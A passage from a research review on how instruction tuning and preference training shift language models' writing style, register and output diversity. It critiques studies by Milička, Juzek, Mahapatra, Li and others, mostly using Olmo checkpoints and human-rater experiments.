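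To rank the models overall, Milička and colleagues square a model's scores on all the dimensions, add the squares and take the square root. In English, the best of the 16 models was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, with a total shift comparable to the normal difference between the two parts of a human text. Most other models shifted toward informational language on Dimension 1 and non-abstract language on Dimension 5 but stayed fairly close to human texts on Dimensions 2 and 6.

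The most consistent shift was on Dimension 3, which the researchers describe as a move toward explicit reference. This direction needs checking because their list has reversed poles. The frequent nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues found would fit a move toward explicit reference, since nominalizations count toward the explicit pole.

Llama 3.1 405B is the only true matched pair in the study. Its tuned version moved away from the base version, and a group of the tuned version's texts scored nearly the same, around −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4. Biber's academic prose averages about −15 on Dimension 1, so these texts are far more informational than almost anything people write. Milička and colleagues treat them as outright failures. If so, they reflect the model's reliability more than its usual style, and an average over all texts would mix the two.

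Continuations of a memoir about hope show a more ordinary difference. The Llama base model kept the author's plain, reflective voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving".

#### A genre effect in GPT-3.5

Genres differed most clearly in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose chat version Milička and colleagues compared with a text-completion version. Humor, mystery, romance and general fiction moved on Dimensions 1 and 2, while press, academic and miscellaneous texts hardly did, so the change isn't a pure shift.

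The distances between genres may not have shrunk. The researchers write that fiction, which normally sits at the opposite pole from informational genres, "became even more skewed", which suggests that it moved further out and would widen the gap. Calculating each genre's average from the public fine-grained results would settle the question.

The completion version is also not a base model, since OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions, as Milička and colleagues explain. The comparison therefore shows how two tuned versions differ, not the effect of tuning a base model. For davinci-002, which is a base model, they found significant average shifts on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4 but no strong genre effect. A base model's output can evidently differ from human text on average while its genres remain distinct.

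#### Temperature and Czech

Temperature had no systematic effect on the benchmark results, and most models had similar profiles at temperatures 0 and 1. One exception was the completion version of GPT-3.5, which did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0. The Czech National Corpus's *AI-Brown* (2025) reports that davinci-002 repeated identical sentences at 0. Because the benchmark uses averages, it can't show whether a low temperature made texts within a genre more alike.

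The shifts were larger in Czech. The best total there, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Some of this gap comes from the formula, because the Czech corpus has more texts, which lowers the standard error, and the total covers eight dimensions instead of six. If models were off by the same number of standard deviations on every dimension in both languages, the Czech total would still be about a third higher. Adjusting for that brings Claude 3 Opus down to about 30, still well above Llama's base model in English.

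Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech text, so the Czech results don't help explain the effects of tuning. They do show that a model's ability to match a style depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on. GPT-3's training data, for example, was 93% English.

### Tracing single words to tuning

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) developed a score for finding words that tuning made more common. They split each of 42,000 abstracts of medical papers in half and had base and tuned versions of models write the second half. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from six families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. All the abstracts date from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT.

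For each word, they measured how often it appeared at least once in a 50-word window of the human, base and tuned texts. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) is then:

the smaller of (tuned − human) and (tuned − base), minus (base − human) if that is above zero

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows. The tuned rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base rate, so the smaller difference is 8 points. The base rate is already 2 points above the human rate, and subtracting those 2 points gives a score of 6 points, or 0.06. The first row of the table shows this example, which comes from Juzek and colleagues, and the other rows use invented figures.

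| Human | Base | Tuned | Rise from base to tuned | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 8 points | 0.06 |
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 2 points | −0.06 |
| 10% | 18% | 30% | 12 points | 0.04 |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 0 |

The third word rose more than the first but has a lower score, because the formula penalizes the base version's overuse both in the difference between tuned and base and in the final subtraction. In the last row, tuning corrected a word that the base version had used too rarely, and the score is zero. TPS therefore filters strictly for new overuse and doesn't measure how much tuning changed a word's frequency.

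The highest-scoring words were mostly small grammatical words, including *to*, *these* and *this*. *Furthermore*, *additionally*, *highlight* and *crucial* also ranked in the top 20. A related score, which measures overuse relative to people and doesn't use the base model, identified 240 of the 291 words on an earlier hand-checked list of words associated with AI.

Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, applied TPS to whole collections of text. They report that tuned text scored higher than base text in all six families, from 1.19 times as high for Llama to 1.73 times for Falcon. A ratio above 1 is almost certain because the score gives weight only to words that the tuned version uses more than the base version. The differences between families are more informative, and suggest that tuning changed Falcon's vocabulary more than Llama's.

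Ming and colleagues also found that tuning generally raised the share of words from French and Latin, such as *enhance*, which tend to sound more formal than words of Germanic origin. Llama's overall share did not rise. The share rose among its nouns and adverbs, but it used fewer of them.

#### Tuned models that look more human

One result from Juzek and colleagues seems to contradict the findings of Reinhart and colleagues. Across all words and punctuation, the tuned versions were closer to human abstracts than the base versions in five of six families. In a check on 8,400 further abstracts, tuning lowered Falcon's score from 0.0346 to 0.0306, close to the 0.0304 for human text. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the result reversed in four families, and tuning's advantage shrank in the others.

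Juzek and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which is a likely reason the base versions looked less human than the tuned ones. Pretraining teaches a base model to match how often each word follows a given text, but it can only reproduce those proportions by sampling. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable word, which makes common words even more common. This explanation fits the base versions' most overused words, such as *result*, *that*, *be* and *also*, and the poor results at temperature 0 for davinci-002 and for GPT-3.5 in completion mode. Because this setting puts base models at a disadvantage, the result doesn't show that tuning makes writing more human in normal use.

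Juzek and colleagues tested only scientific abstracts, so their results can't show that tuning makes genres converge. They interpret the pattern as an exaggeration of typical scientific wording, but abstracts would look the same if tuning had made all writing more formal. Running the test on short stories could distinguish the two explanations. If *furthermore* became more common there too, tuning would be adding formal wording in general, whereas an increase only in abstracts would mean tuning was making the genres more distinct.

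### Does context explain the difference?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning is not the cause of register drift. In this account, pretraining teaches a model the right way to write in each context. The training text includes stories, forum posts and much else, but users mostly ask for explanations, so a model's answers resemble the explanatory part of that text, which has many headings and lists, rather than the average of the whole. Mahapatra calls this "context shift". Headings and lists then reinforce themselves, because text that follows one heading is likely to include another.

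The first part of this argument is a fair criticism of some comparisons. Suppose guides make up 2% of a corpus and have 5 headings per 1,000 words, and everything else has 0.1. The corpus average is about 0.2, so a person who wrote a normal guide would appear to use 25 times too many headings. Comparing a model's essays with a corpus average creates the same kind of mismatch that misled Biber and Gray when they combined *Time* with newspapers.

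But context shift doesn't explain the main results from matched continuation. Reinhart and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same 500 words of speech, fiction or news, and compared each continuation with the next part of the same text. Both versions of Llama 3 had the same task, so users' choice of task can't fully explain why one version stayed closer to the human text than the other.

Tuning could itself create a context shift. A tuned model may treat almost any prompt as a request for an explanation, even when the text so far is a film script. This version of the argument fits the results better, but it makes tuning part of the cause.

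#### What four pairs can show

Mahapatra's main evidence is a comparison of four pairs of base and tuned models on 24 features, mostly punctuation, headings, lists and stock phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divides the model's rate by the rate in a large corpus, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows the average ratio across features.

| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
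|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't make the divergence worse. However, the divergence rose in three of the four pairs, and the average change is +373%. The test has too little power to show that there is no effect, because it can't distinguish even a change this large from chance.

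The averages are also a poor basis for a test, because a single feature can dominate them. Headings account for more than four fifths of the tuned OLMo model's average. If only one of 24 features increases, a paired t-test comparing the two versions gives a test statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.33, whether that feature doubles or becomes a thousand times as common. This is because the increase raises the average difference and its standard error by the same amount.

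The ratio of about 2,097 for OLMo's headings depends on the corpus used for comparison. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a sample of Dolma, their training corpus, in which headings make up 0.000042% of tokens. Mahapatra compared most other models with the Pile, an older public corpus, where the figure is 0.034%, about 800 times as high. Against the Pile, the tuned OLMo model's heading ratio would be about 2.6.

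The Mistral models are not an exact match, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2. All 15 prompts ask for an analysis or discussion of topics such as remote work or climate change, so they can't show whether the effect of tuning varies by genre. But both versions of each model received the same prompts, so the choice of topics can't explain why three of the tuned versions had higher averages.

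The results are consistent with tuning having a large or small effect on headings and stock phrases, or perhaps no effect for some models. They provide little evidence about the grammatical features that Reinhart and colleagues studied.

#### Training for more varied output

Mahapatra also tested a remedy. During pretraining, a model normally minimizes its prediction error. Mahapatra subtracted λ times the entropy of the model's predictions from that error, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, and trained four copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, with different values of λ.

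| λ | Average ratio to corpus rates | Distance from 1 | Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 28% | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 41% | 54 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 70% | 239 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 80% | 787 |

Mahapatra recommends λ = 5 because its output is the most varied and its average ratio is closer to 1 than without the entropy term. But its perplexity is 16 times the normal model's, which means that it is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 787 options instead of 48. Mahapatra argues that this reflects diversity rather than poor quality. However, random words would also form many distinct sequences, and the preference-matching model that Xiao and colleagues found to write gibberish also had a high perplexity. Having readers rate the texts would be a better test.

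The evidence in the table is stronger for λ = 0.1, which brought the average ratio almost to 1 and increased variety while raising perplexity by only about a tenth. The average ratio still needs to be interpreted with caution, because large errors in opposite directions can average to 1. At λ = 5, the model used *robust* 4.6 times as often as it appears in the corpus and never used several of the other phrases.

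None of the four models was tuned. The experiment shows that a change to pretraining can alter a small model's stock phrases, but not whether later preference tuning would undo that effect.

### Grammar in conversation

Results are more consistent across eight pairs of base and tuned models than across four. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) studied whether models reuse the grammar of the person they are talking to, as people do without noticing. For example, someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother".

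The data came from 707 short English dialogues in which Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, had replaced one of the speakers. Eberstadt broke each turn into grammar rules, such as a sentence consisting of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and checked which rules from the human turn reappeared in the reply.

In all eight pairs, the tuned version repeated more of the rules, by 2 to 9 percentage points. If tuning had no effect, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be only 0.8%. With four pairs, that chance would be 12.5%, the lowest result the test can give.

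The tuned models repeated more of their partners' grammatical rules, but their replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns from other conversations, because the replies contained more grammatical structure in total. The extra repetition therefore doesn't mean that the tuned models adapted more closely to their partners. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of distinct rules, the tuned versions had about 40% lower odds of reusing a given rule. This comparison is only descriptive, since tuning itself changes how much structure a reply contains.

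The tuned versions reused their partner's grammar less than the base versions did, which brought them closer to human behavior. At a given amount of structure, the odds of reuse were roughly 2 to 2.5 times as high for the base versions as for people, while three of the tuned versions showed no clear difference from people. Tuning seems to make replies grammatically richer and less dependent on the previous turn.

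A model that depends less on the grammar of its context could also adapt less to a genre. Eberstadt's data can't be used to test this, because all the dialogues are casual exchanges from websites for English learners, and the models' replies were limited to 40 tokens.

### What a matched pair leaves open

A tuned model has gone through all the training that follows pretraining, so differences between its writing and the base model's could come from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, from preference optimization, or from both. The word "preference" in the name of the TPS score is misleading because Ming and colleagues use "preference learning" for all of this later training. They acknowledge that the score can't separate instruction tuning from preference optimization. Reinhart and colleagues likewise attribute their results to "instruction tuning" as a whole, because the companies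 had not documented the process in enough detail. Separating the effects of each step requires versions of a model that developers saved between steps.

The two versions also usually receive different prompts, because tuned models need an instruction to continue a text. Milička and colleagues asked the tuned models for at least 5,000 words, and Juzek and colleagues told theirs to reply only with the continuation.

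A system prompt alone can change a model's register substantially. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue the same English texts with a short prompt and with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt, which tells the model that it is ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted the continuations far along Biber's dimensions, by similar amounts in every genre. The resulting profile was closer to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5's profile with the short prompt. The model was not trained further between the two tests, so a similar shift between a base and a tuned version could come partly from the prompt.

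Tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that these templates reduce the variety of meanings and topics in tuned models' output. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes an example in which researchers asked each model 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

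*Mind the Gap* (2025) comes closest to separating the effects of training from those of prompt format. Base and tuned models wrote stories from the same completion prompt, and the tuned models also wrote stories from a chat version of it. With the shared prompt, the tuned models' stories were less diverse than the base models', so format was not the only cause of the drop in diversity. The chat template typically reduced diversity further. The comparison is still imperfect because the base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story.

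These three studies measured how varied the output was, so their results are about narrowing. A test of convergence could use the same design, but it would need to cover several genres and grammatical features and have the base and tuned versions continue the same text, both without a chat template.

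## Studies that follow one model through its training stages

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can help identify which stage changed the model's writing. If a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints write differently from the same prompt, the method, data or settings of the DPO stage must have caused the difference. Most companies release only the first and last versions of a model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so most stage-by-stage studies use them.

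Kirk and colleagues published an early result of this kind in 2024, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Their tests included summarization, where less variety across summaries of different texts is narrowing within one genre, so the second finding does not by itself show convergence.

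### Four versions of one model writing fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, come closest to a test of convergence at each stage. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each version continued human stories from three sources:

- *The New Yorker*, with 3,023 professionally edited stories from 1945 to 2019
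- Tell Me a Story, a collection of 230 stories that 28 recruited writers produced from prompts in workshops
- StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, with 100 stories

The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from every cut, and the researchers compared these with the human ending.

They measured three properties. The first is thematic variation, which is the standard deviation of the distances between the meaning embeddings of neighboring sentences, divided by the average distance. It is high when a story sometimes stays on one subject and sometimes jumps to another. One human story moves from a night in a pub to "Election day is finally here" with no transition. The RLVR version's continuation stays in the pub and adds one plan after another for a street dance.

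The second property, emotional charge, is the percentage of sentences that a classifier labels as conflict (such as anger) or as surprise and curiosity. Li and colleagues measured the third property, style, with style embeddings instead of Biber's dimensions. They calculated the squared MMD between model and human text, and the variance in style across stories. The table shows the results for *New Yorker* stories.

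| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style distance from human text | | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Style variance relative to human text | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Emotional charge | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Thematic variation | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

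SFT and DPO both moved the model's style away from the human stories, and by the DPO stage its style varied half as much. RLVR changed little. That fits the theory that rewarding correct answers has little effect on style, although Olmo 3's RLVR stage also uses scores from a judge model.

A single model might seem uniform next to *The New Yorker* simply because the magazine has many authors. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote from the same opening. The variance in style among these continuations was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and 0.37 times after DPO, so the model's own range had shrunk. The narrowing also appeared when style was measured by countable features such as commas, function words and word length instead of style embeddings, with the RLVR version's variance at 0.73 times the human level.

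The base model's figures are harder to interpret. Dividing its average word count by its average sentence count gives 41 words per sentence for *New Yorker* continuations, compared with 16 in the human endings. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words more likely. A base model spreads its probability over more words than a tuned one, so a high temperature probably damages its text more. Part of the base model's sixfold variance may come from rambling or garbled passages.

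### How much the prompt explains

The base model received only the story so far, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it in the same style and voice. To separate the effects of prompt and training, Li and colleagues gave the base model a plain-text version of the instruction.

For *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The starting figure is lower than 6.03 because this test used a matched set of stories and a different comparison space. SFT then reduced the variance to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34. Most of the apparent effect of SFT on variance in the main results therefore comes from the prompt.

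The other two sources show no such effect. The instruction changed the base model's variance only from 0.75 to 0.78 for Tell Me a Story and from 0.95 to 1.01 for StoryStar. In StoryStar continuations, SFT then raised the variance to 1.45, and DPO cut it to 0.31.

The instruction affected the other measures less. It lowered the emotional charge of *New Yorker* continuations from 79% to 69%, still far above the 37% after SFT, and moved thematic variation slightly closer to the human level. It also didn't include the chat template, so differences between the base and SFT versions may still reflect the change of format as well as the training. The SFT, DPO and RLVR versions all received the same prompt in the same format, so the step from SFT to DPO is much easier to interpret.

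### When the three sources converged

Human *New Yorker* stories differ clearly in style from the other two sources, which resemble each other. The largest style distance between any two sources is 0.61 in human text and 0.01 in the RLVR version's text. Emotional charge differs by up to 17.8 percentage points between sources in human text and by up to 3.3 points in the RLVR version's text. The range of thematic variation falls from 0.0116 to 0.0037, which is a drop of about 68%, although the paper reports 62%.

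The fall in style distance is good evidence of convergence. For each comparison, Li and colleagues set the scale of the MMD by the typical distance between the sentences being compared. If each source had only become less varied in style while the averages stayed equally far apart, the gaps between sources would have grown relative to that scale and the style distance would have risen.

Li and colleagues report style distances between sources only for humans and RLVR, so these distances cannot show when the convergence happened. But their appendices give the other measures for every source at every stage. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest source, calculated from those figures. Average sentence length is not one of the study's own measures and is calculated here by dividing the number of words by the number of sentences.

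| Gap between highest and lowest source | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional charge (percentage points) | 17.8 | 45.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Thematic variation | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Average sentence length (words) | 4.2 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After SFT, the sources still differed from each other more than human sources do in thematic variation and sentence length, but about two thirds as much in emotional charge. After DPO, they differed much less than human sources do on all three measures. Relative to human text, therefore, DPO produced most of the convergence in this model.

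SFT removed 33 points of the base model's gap in emotional charge and DPO removed 9, but this comparison favors SFT. The base model had exaggerated the difference between the sources, and giving it the instruction is enough to reduce the gap to about 32 points. In thematic variation, the gap is about 0.015 both for the base model with the instruction and after SFT, so DPO accounts for all of the reduction.

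The thematic result is the least secure of the three. The 95% confidence interval for the human gap runs from 0.005 to 0.021, and the interval for RLVR from 0.002 to 0.005, so the true reduction could be small. The emotion classifier is also only 66% accurate on four categories. Li and colleagues estimate that its errors make differences look smaller than they are. Since they used the same classifier at every stage, those errors are unlikely to explain why the gap shrank so much between SFT and DPO.

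The model's text was less emotionally charged than the human text for all three sources, by 20 points for *The New Yorker* and 6 or 7 for the others, so emotional charge both fell overall and became more similar across sources. The RLVR version's style ended up close to both amateur sources and far from *The New Yorker*. It may have matched the amateur stories without adapting to them, because its usual style already resembled theirs.

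#### A check on the single-target theory

The SFT checkpoint shows how the model wrote just before preference training, so it allows a more direct test of the prediction that a single target shrinks the gap between genres and the variance within them by the same factor.

In thematic variation, the gap between sources fell to about 27% of its size at SFT. Within *New Yorker* continuations, the middle 90% of values went from 0.052–0.146 to 0.056–0.108, a range 55% as wide. If the two distributions have similar shapes, the variance fell to about 31%, close to the 27% for the gap between sources. The averages also moved toward a common value of roughly 0.08. *The New Yorker* and StoryStar came down to it from 0.089 and 0.095, while Tell Me a Story, already at 0.080, barely moved.

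A single target would produce this result, but the figures are rounded, there are only three sources, and the variance comes from one of them. Raters are also unlikely to have judged thematic variation directly, so it could have changed because it correlates with something else that the preference data favored.

#### Other models and other genres

The strong convergence may be specific to Olmo. Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models, without the stages in between. Emotional charge fell in every source for every model, but the gap between sources did not always shrink. The gap narrowed from about 38 points to 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 18 in the matching human texts, and stayed at about 8 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 11 points to 21, and *The New Yorker*, the most charged source in human writing, became the least charged. Changes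 in style variance were also inconsistent, with a rise in Llama's continuations of the two amateur sources.

All three sources are also short fiction. The difference between a *New Yorker* story and a StoryStar one is closer to Biber and Gray's contrast between *Time* and newspapers than to the contrast between conversation and academic prose. A model could stop making this distinction and still write news and fiction very differently. However, every prompt contained at least 40% of a human story, which gave the model a long sample of the style to follow. Li and colleagues expect larger effects when a model writes freely.

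### Is flattening just good editing?

The changes after the base stage could be improvements, since an editor might also cut excess emotion and smooth out an erratic plot. Li and colleagues give two replies to this reading.

Their first claim is that training pushes the tuned model past the human level of emotion and leaves it further from human writing than the base model was. The model does overshoot, but their own figures mostly contradict the claim that it ends up further away. In *New Yorker* continuations, the base model's emotional charge is 38 points above the human level, and the RLVR version's is 20 points below it. Only the share of neutral sentences ends up further from the human level, by about one point.

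The stronger reply is that the tuned model's style differs most from *New Yorker* stories, which are professionally edited. If training had the effect of good editing, the model's output should have moved toward these stories. One magazine doesn't represent all professional fiction, but the result is evidence against the idea that the model has learned literary discipline.

The study included no reader survey, so it doesn't show that readers prefer the human or the base version. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, an AI judge chose stories by tuned Olmo 3 models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned models' stories were much more alike. Each story can improve while the collection becomes more repetitive. Someone who asks for one bedtime story may only benefit, but a magazine editor who receives a thousand submissions from the same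 model would notice the repetition.

### Narrowing has no fixed stage

Studies with other measures and models disagree about which stage reduces variety most. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is calculated from the entropy of the model's output:

branching factor = e^(total entropy / number of tokens)

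Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models writing stories. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always wrote the same text would have a factor of 1. SFT caused the larger drop in the 7B model and DPO in the 13B model. In a separate set of public checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT had by far the largest effect, and it made no difference whether SFT was followed by DPO or by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

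*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the 7B versions of Olmo 3. Its main measure is how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table lists its results alongside the branching factors and Li and colleagues' comparison of continuations from the same opening.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor in stories | −42.3% | −20.5% | |
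| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor in stories | −14.9% | −25.6% | |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | Branching factor in stories | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 | |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Differences in meaning, % of base | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Differences in meaning, % of base | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Olmo 32B Instruct | Style variance from one opening, % of base | −17 | −46 | +6 |

The two Olmo 3 7B lineages are the most informative pair because they start from the same base model and go through the same three stages with different data. The Think model lost most of its variety during SFT, where most of the answers came from two models. The Instruct model's SFT answers came from more sources, and DPO then removed much more of its variety. Both models ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety.

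How much variety DPO removes therefore depends on how much SFT has left. The small drop at DPO in the Think model doesn't show that DPO would preserve variety in a model that had more left. The Instruct figures also partly reflect the Think model's training, because SFT for the Instruct model started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. Training on the broader data then restored some of that variety, so the 38% is a net figure. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, the model kept 93% of its variety on average.

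The result also depends on the measure. In the Think model's stories, differences in meaning fell by more than half, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A study of grammatical features could find either a fall or a rise in variation, so these figures can't replace such a study.

Story plots show a similar change. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), judges read a reference story and two candidates, then picked the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference. When the same model had written the reference and one of the candidates, they usually picked that candidate. This happened least often for Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT, at 62.6%, and more often for its DPO and RL versions. The rate for stories by people was 30.8%, so the SFT version was already much more repetitive than a group of human writers. The researchers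 left out the base model because its stories were incoherent.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that the difference in how models adapt to prestigious and stigmatized dialects shrank at both stages. It shrank more at SFT in all seven model lineages that had a released base model.

### What the preference pairs contain

If the effect of DPO varies this much, the preference data may explain why. A feature should become more common if it appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

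In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed Llama and OLMo 2 models through training and measured which passages the models relied on when a question came with a passage. After SFT, all the models relied more on passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question.

DPO largely undid these tendencies in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama-3.1-8B. This matched a difference in their preference data. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, preferred answers scored only 0.008 higher than rejected ones in the smaller model's data, but 0.031 higher in the larger model's. Across the features studied, the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers broadly matched the model's tendency after DPO, though the match was weaker on a task that involved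 checking claims.

The two models also differ in size and in their SFT data, so this isn't a controlled test of the preference pairs. Using a passage is also different from writing in a register, but the method would transfer easily. Researchers could count nouns, contractions and participle clauses in the preferred and rejected answers for each genre, and check whether the differences predict how the model's writing changes between SFT and DPO. For example, if the preferred answers had more nouns than the rejected ones in every genre, the model would probably use more nouns after DPO.

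Counting only the preferred answers wouldn't be enough. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four current models write 20,000 stories and found that 88% contained at least one of 11 words, such as *lighthouse*, *Elias* and *clockmaker*. They then searched the data used to train Olmo 3 after the base stage. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

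The SFT data has far more stories, and 2,092 of them contain one of the words, compared with 548 in the DPO data, so these percentages may not mean that the later stages are the source. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not train the model to favor lighthouses. Still, they found that fewer than 4% of the stories contain these words, which shows that a model's habits can be far more common in its output than in its training data.

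### How much belongs to the preference stage

Li and colleagues' figures give a rough breakdown by training stage for the 32B Olmo model's fiction. The gap in emotional charge between sources ended 14.5 points below the human gap. SFT accounts for 5.5 of those points, DPO for 8.7 (about 60%) and RLVR for the rest. For thematic variation and sentence length, the gaps were still wider than in human text after SFT, so DPO accounts for nearly all of the reduction below the human level.

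The shift away from *New Yorker* style is split more evenly between SFT and DPO. Style distance rose by 0.16 from the base version to the SFT version and by 0.13 from SFT to DPO, though the change of prompt may explain part of the first increase. The preference stage's share of the narrowing differs between models. It removed very little variety from Olmo 3 7B Think but accounted for most of the loss in the 32B model.

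There is not yet enough evidence to apply the 60% figure to other models or to broader differences, such as those between news and conversation. No study covered here measures Biber's features at each training stage across several genres, though the public OLMo checkpoints would make such a study possible.

Even where DPO causes the convergence, human taste may not explain it. AI models supplied most of the preferences for Olmo 3's Instruct models, so the convergence at this stage could reflect the writing habits of the large model that wrote many of the preferred answers, or the preferences of the AI judge. To find out whether people would push a model in the same direction, researchers need to directly test human raters and the reward models trained on their choices.

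## What raters and reward models prefer

Human raters and reward models both favor certain stylistic features, especially length and formatting. Such a preference makes genres converge only if it is similar across genres, and there is far less evidence on that point than on the preferences themselves.

### Do raters like the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer texts containing the words that tuning makes more common. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more often. *Nuanced* rose the most proportionally, from 0.6 to 51 occurrences per million words, and *underscore* rose from 4 to 125.

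The researchers then needed pairs of abstracts that differed in these words but little else. The tuned Llama wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. They scored each abstract by adding up the increases of all its words, so one *underscore* counted far more than one *of*. For the 30 lists with the widest range of scores, they paired each list's highest-scoring abstract with its lowest-scoring one. The two had the same topic and almost the same length, 105 and 104 words on average. The researchers had already removed abstracts containing *delve* or any of 20 other notorious words, because of a backlash against those words.

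Of the 400 participants, 90% came from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The researchers recruited in the Global South because companies often hire raters there. They asked each participant to compare 20 pairs of abstracts. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained, about 135 per pair. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

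A chi-square test gives a probability below 1% of such a result by chance, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though the same raters and pairs appear many times. A second model accounts for this repetition, but its reported significance test compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Raters may well have a slight preference for these words, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish one.

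A slight preference could still matter, since training at β = 0.1 would turn a 52.4% preference into 72%. The results for *nuanced* are harder to explain if raters' taste caused the overuse. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained this word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterward, and it depends on a minority of the 30 pairs. But *nuanced* had increased more than any other word, so if raters dislike it, something else must have made it common.

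The abstracts in a pair could also differ in sentence structure, because Llama wrote each one from scratch. Swapping single words in an otherwise identical abstract would isolate the effect of word choice. Every text was a scientific abstract, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would welcome *underscore* in a letter.

### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a more general preference for typical text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore favor a conventional answer over an unusual one that is just as good.

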